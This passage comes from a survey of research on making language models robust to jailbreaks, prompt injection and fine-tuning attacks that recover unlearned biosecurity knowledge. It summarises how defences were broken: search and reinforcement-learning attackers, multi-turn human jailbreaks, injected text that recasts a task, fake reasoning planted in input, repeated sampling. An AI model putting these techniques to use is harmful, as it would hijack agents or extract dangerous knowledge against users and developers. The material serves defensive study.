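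Running Deeb and Roger's attack on independent facts, with many optimizers and learning rates, could show whether an ability is really gone. Nguyen and colleagues ran a weaker test, using the same learning rate for every attack. They removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with negative preference optimization, a common unlearning method, both alone and with BECON's extra terms. After three passes of fine-tuning on the forgotten material, accuracy on the WMDP questions rose from 26% to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. After fine-tuning on 60 examples from that material, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. BECON clearly helped, but the rise to 36% suggests the knowledge was beginning to return.

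Slowing an attacker can be enough when the defender controls the fine-tuning run. Some companies fine-tune a model on a customer's data without releasing the weights, so they choose the learning rate and the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a customer who submits 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 23.9 with ordinary safety training and 3.7 with BECON. The score was 10.4 with only the plateau part of BECON and 20.1 with only the condition-number part, so combining them helped in this setting. With BECON, the model also learned the customer's mathematics task better than with ordinary safety training.

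Once a model's weights are public, nobody can limit the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker runs, so the useful measure of a defence is how much training it adds to the attack. BECON adds between 10 and 50 passes through a small dataset on a 7-billion-parameter model, which takes little compute.

### Removing the knowledge or never teaching it

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Filip Sondej and colleagues kept the simulated attacker but changed how the outer step uses it. MUDMAN is a form of meta-unlearning, which means that, like TAR, it unlearns with the help of a copy of the model that a simulated attacker has fine-tuned. Unlike TAR, at each step it updates a weight only if the gradient for unlearning and the gradient for preserving other abilities have the same sign.

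Suppose the unlearning gradient for three weights is $(2,-1,3)$ and the preserving gradient is $(1,4,2)$. MUDMAN changes only the first and third weights, where the gradients have the same sign and one update serves both purposes. It also rescales the unlearning gradients to control their size. In Sondej and colleagues' tests, this made the unlearned abilities harder to recover than TAR did. The masking addresses one of TAR's worst problems, the damage to the model's other abilities. But MUDMAN still depends on a simulated attacker, whose fine-tuning runs are only a sample of those a real attacker could try.

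*Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses no inner adversary. It filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which is 20 times as many steps as TAR reliably withstood. The models and tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the choice of test.

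Deeb and Roger's definition helps explain the difference. An unlearned model usually still contains the answers, so an attacker only needs to change how it responds, and a few hundred unrelated facts are enough for that. If the model never saw the answers, the attacker has to find the missing text and train the model on it, since changing the optimizer, the seed or the warm-up schedule adds no knowledge. Training against simulated attacks tries to make fine-tuning fail, whereas filtering doesn't block fine-tuning but leaves the attacker with much more to teach.

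Someone with enough of the right text and enough compute can still train the knowledge back in. Filters also miss some documents, and a capable model may use ordinary science to infer part of what was removed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given in the prompt, so a search tool can bypass the safeguard without changing the weights.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so Deeb and Roger dismiss it as impractical for existing models, which would have to be retrained. It is better suited to removing knowledge than behaviour. A model can write a threatening letter or a fraudulent email using only what it needs for harmless writing, so there is no separate body of text to leave out. To prevent such harms, developers who release weights still depend on methods like TAR and BECON.

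## Attackers with larger budgets, human attackers and deployed models

Most of the tests so far used standard attacks at standard settings, and the people who built the defence often ran the tests themselves. An outsider can instead study how a defence works, design an attack for it and keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this with twelve recent defences for language models. Most of them had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

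### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that a model working for someone else will follow them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools, because a hijacked agent can send out private data or delete files.

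Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient:** GCG, which they used against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model gets five tries at each case and sees the defended system's response and a score after each. It runs 32 such sessions per case, and its weights change as it learns what works.
- **Search:** a language model reads earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then proposes eight new ones. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
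- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence, so the results show whether someone can break a defence but don't rank the defences. For defences that work with any agent, the table gives the result for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
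| Circuit Breakers | Training that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore instructions inside data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | Search | 96% |
| RPO | Protective prompt, optimized against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Special markers around trusted text | Search | 99% |
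| Prompt Sandwiching | User's request repeated after the outside text | Search | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Search | 94% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request, to compare actions | Search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Check on whether the text distracts a second model | Reinforcement learning | Every case |

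On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, the search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with a full description.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on existing attacks, so comparing it with the original shows what such training can achieve. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues ran their own tests on 80 cases from the benchmark, with the following results.

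| Model, no other defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training stopped most of the fixed attacks, but it raised the median number of queries a searching attacker needed by only about 23, leaving out cases where the search failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than MetaSecAlign did, but the fixed attack's 0% success rate would have wrongly suggested that GPT-5 Mini was completely safe.

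The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the human participants attempted, while at least one person succeeded in each of them. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of human skill, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

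### What the twelve defences reveal about inner adversaries

These results are only indirect evidence about inner adversaries, because most of the twelve defences had none. The four detectors learned from known attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching involve no training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign used adversarial examples in training, but Nasr and colleagues compare them to early image defences that trained on precomputed or weak attacks. They add that only training that optimizes attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

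RPO comes closer to having an inner adversary, because it generates attacks automatically and optimizes a protective prompt against them. But GCG still succeeded 96% of the time. The outer step may be the main weakness, since it can change only the prompt, not the model's weights.

*DataSentinel* (2025) is the clearest case, because it trains its detector with a min-max objective. The detector is a model instructed to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If that text contains an injected instruction, the model tends to follow it and leave out the key, so a missing key signals an attack. Training alternates between searching for injected text that the current detector would miss and updating the detector to catch it. Searching over every combination of user task and injected task would take too much compute, so each round samples one injected task. In the paper's tests, the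 detector caught nearly all attacks, including GCG attacks that could change the whole text.

Nasr and colleagues' attacker had to fool the detector and also make the target model do a different task, such as sorting messages into spam and normal instead of judging their sentiment. It did both, and the target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence. The successful text presented the new task as a redefinition of the old one. The attacker scored very poorly at first and improved quickly once it had found a few partial successes, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defence worked.

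Data Sentinel's failure was a search gap if its attack set contains all possible text, and a coverage gap if the set contains only the kinds of text that the inner search could realistically reach. R2D2's defeat by a prompt template is similar. Neither defence used a strong and varied inner attack, so these failures don't show that a defence that did would also fail.

The reinforcement-learning attacker also had an objective gap. In tests on StruQ, it could choose both its prompt and the phrase the model had to produce. It learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score because models tend to continue such repetition, but exposed no real weakness. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, but a training loop that runs thousands of attacks would train on many such false successes unless the developer noticed.

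### Thirty minutes with a chatbot

Human attackers have also tested a defence with a genuine inner adversary. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, who attack models professionally to find weaknesses. The red teamers could only chat with the models, for as many turns as they liked, and choose among three levels of randomness. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as a success only if the human reviewers and GPT-4o all classified it as one.

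One of the defences was Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training (LAT), whose inner attack perturbs hidden activations. DERTA trains the model to refuse later in its answers as well as at the start. All the defences in the table started from Llama-3-8B.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
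| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Circuit Breakers and LAT looked about equally safe under automated attacks, but human red teamers broke LAT far more often than Circuit Breakers. A developer choosing between them from the automated results alone would have had almost no reason to expect this. The red teamers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial defence whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

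About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while all six automated attacks used a single turn. So part of the 65-point difference for LAT exists because the automated attacks didn't cover multi-turn jailbreaks. People may also be better at searching, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody limited the red teamers to one turn. The red teamers could also make unlimited queries within their 30 minutes, and they cost far more than the automated attacks.

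The comparison doesn't include an undefended Llama-3-8B, so it doesn't show how much LAT helped against human attackers. One red teamer found the LAT model harder to break than most models, while another thought it only marginally harder than ordinary Llama 3 and used the same tactics on both. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest of the four defences.

Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, using 43 biosecurity questions and a version of Llama-3-8B unlearned with RMU. The red teamers recovered answers to 11 more questions than all six automated attacks combined, without changing the weights. They had 240 hours in total and no technical training in biosecurity, and they succeeded less often than on the other requests. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearned models usually still contain the knowledge they were trained to forget, and shows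 that an attacker doesn't always need fine-tuning to recover it.

### When both sides add compute

A single attack success rate measures a defence against only one attacker budget. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), mostly from the research organisation FAR AI, measured how that rate changes as attacker and defender use more compute. They used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. Classification makes an attack's success easy to check and allows comparisons across a wide range of model sizes, which for their Pythia models ran from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

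Each round of adversarial training began by attacking 200 examples using the current model and adding the results to a pool. The model was then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. The inner attack was usually GCG with a ten-token suffix.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* also found that the benefit of size in chatbots depends on the attack.

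Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

#### How far the robustness carries over

Robustness to GCG also held when Howe and colleagues ran the attack for more steps than in training. In models of all sizes, this robustness carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients.

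Training against a weak attack carried over less well. The weakest inner attack tried random ten-token suffixes until one worked or its budget ran out. In small models, training against it lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that a large model needs more sophisticated methods to resist GCG, and that training on random suffixes doesn't teach them.

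The position of the attack mattered even more. After training on suffixes, large models kept most of their robustness when the adversarial tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. The vocabulary and search method were the same, so moving the tokens to the front was enough to create a large coverage gap. The test with tokens at the beginning used only one random seed because it takes much more compute.

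#### Attack and defence budgets

Let $C_D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $C_A$ the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a given model, the relation is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that

$$C_A = k\,C_D^{\,s}.$$

In the spam experiments, $s$ was below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for instance, a developer who used four times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only twice as much. So when both double their compute, the attack success rate goes up. The slope was even worse for the defender when the test attack or its position differed from the one used in training.

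Larger models improve the defender's position by raising $k$ for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking could eventually require more compute than defending, but it didn't at any model size they tested.

The defender also trains the model once to protect it from everyone, whereas GCG needs a new search for each message, and this can favour the defender even when $s$ is below 1. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on a single message succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as this one attack, the success rate fell below 10%.

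These results are for short suffixes on classifiers. The balance between developer and attacker could change if the developer used an inner attack that needs less compute than GCG, such as one on activations, or if the attacker used a better search.

When the attacker is a language model, its capability matters as well as its compute budget. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs and found that attack success drops sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker. A developer who trains a new model against an older, weaker attacker may therefore miss many failures that a stronger attacker would easily find.

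### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also retry the same request many times without improving the attack. How much this helps depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average over 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts at each will succeed on about 63 of them. But if one request always works and the other 99 never do, 100 attempts at each will succeed on one.

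A test that makes one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact way to use repeated attempts. Make $M$ attempts on a request, and let $k$ be the number that succeed. If we draw $N$ of these attempts at random, the chance that at least one of them succeeded is

$$1-\frac{(M-k)(M-k-1)\cdots(M-k-N+1)}{M(M-1)\cdots(M-N+1)}.$$

Averaging this chance over all requests gives the attack success rate for $N$ attempts. If 2 of 100 attempts on a request succeed, ten attempts have a 19% chance of including a success. The rate describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same answer, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

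Ordinary randomness in a model's answers can be enough for a harmful request to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated harmful requests without changing a word. Every request appeared to succeed eventually when the test only checked for refusal phrases. The success rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers and about 42% in an informal review by hand. Repeated sampling raises the real success rate, but it also inflates the measured rate because an inaccurate judge has more chances to make a mistake.

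Best-of-N jailbreaking randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and language models shown both successful and failed versions couldn't identify what set them apart. The outer step can therefore learn little from any one successful version, so it has to lower the chance of success across all versions.

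Lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds is still valuable. If training cuts it from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker needs about 693 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A service that notices repeated attacks and blocks the account may stop the attacker before then.

Extrapolating from few attempts is risky. Earlier work described the success rate as a power law in the number of attempts, switching to exponential behaviour at higher numbers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law and finds that the switch could come from testing a limited number of requests. After enough attempts, only the hardest requests remain, and the curve mostly reflects those few.

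### What developers report

Developers of deployed models now train against automated attackers and publish some of the results, mainly for prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google reported that adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 had reduced attack success rates by an average of about 47% across three attacks that adapt to the model. The rate fell most for an attack that searches over random tokens. The results included a calendar scenario absent from the training data.

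Google also tried a large set of attacks that it had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, a relative fall of 80%. The improvement therefore looked much larger when measured with old attacks than with attacks aimed at the new model.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar approach for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and trained new versions of the agent against it. According to ITPro, OpenAI prioritized attacks that worked at the time. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

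#### GPT-Red

OpenAI's next attacker, GPT-Red, was much larger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red learned to attack a varied population of defender models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

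GPT-Red was a strong inner adversary compared with human red teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, on scenarios GPT-Red had not seen in training, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for the humans. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite, although their 100% figure for humans counted a success by any participant. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also tricked a live AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

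The trained model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than earlier models on OpenAI's tests. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered an attack that plants fake reasoning in the model's input. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months before. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and also tested for excessive refusals.

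Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environments were new, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used in training. The low rate shows that the model learned to resist GPT-Red, but a test with an attacker trained afresh against GPT-5.6 would be more informative. The rate is also per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

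#### Success by number of attempts

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, include some results for repeated attempts. The table combines figures from two VentureBeat articles and two articles by The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*. Safeguards are extra protections around the model.

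| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, same test with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | – |
| Opus 4.8, same test with safeguards | 2.09% | – |
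| Opus 4.8, general test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have beaten Opus 4.5 in 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially after a hundred attempts, so some cases must be much harder than others, or later attempts must resemble earlier ones. The 39% estimate for GPT-5.6 is probably too high for the same reason.

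An attack's success depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding but usually gave way in a graphical interface. The newer Opus 4.8 scored worse in coding, but it faced an adaptive attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since each new model differs from the last in many ways.

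Opus 5 withstood all the attacks in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat describes the 129 environments used for Opus 4.8 as held out from training, which suggests that Anthropic trained on others like them. If the scenarios are independent, the true failure rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2%.

Training on more attacks doesn't always help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports a case in which the extra training left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be mostly repeats of one. Most of the attacks from Liu and colleagues' jailbreak attacker likewise used a single tactic.

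Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by outsiders. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, their true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But that estimate applies only to attackers as skilled as those who tried. Willison thinks the training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.
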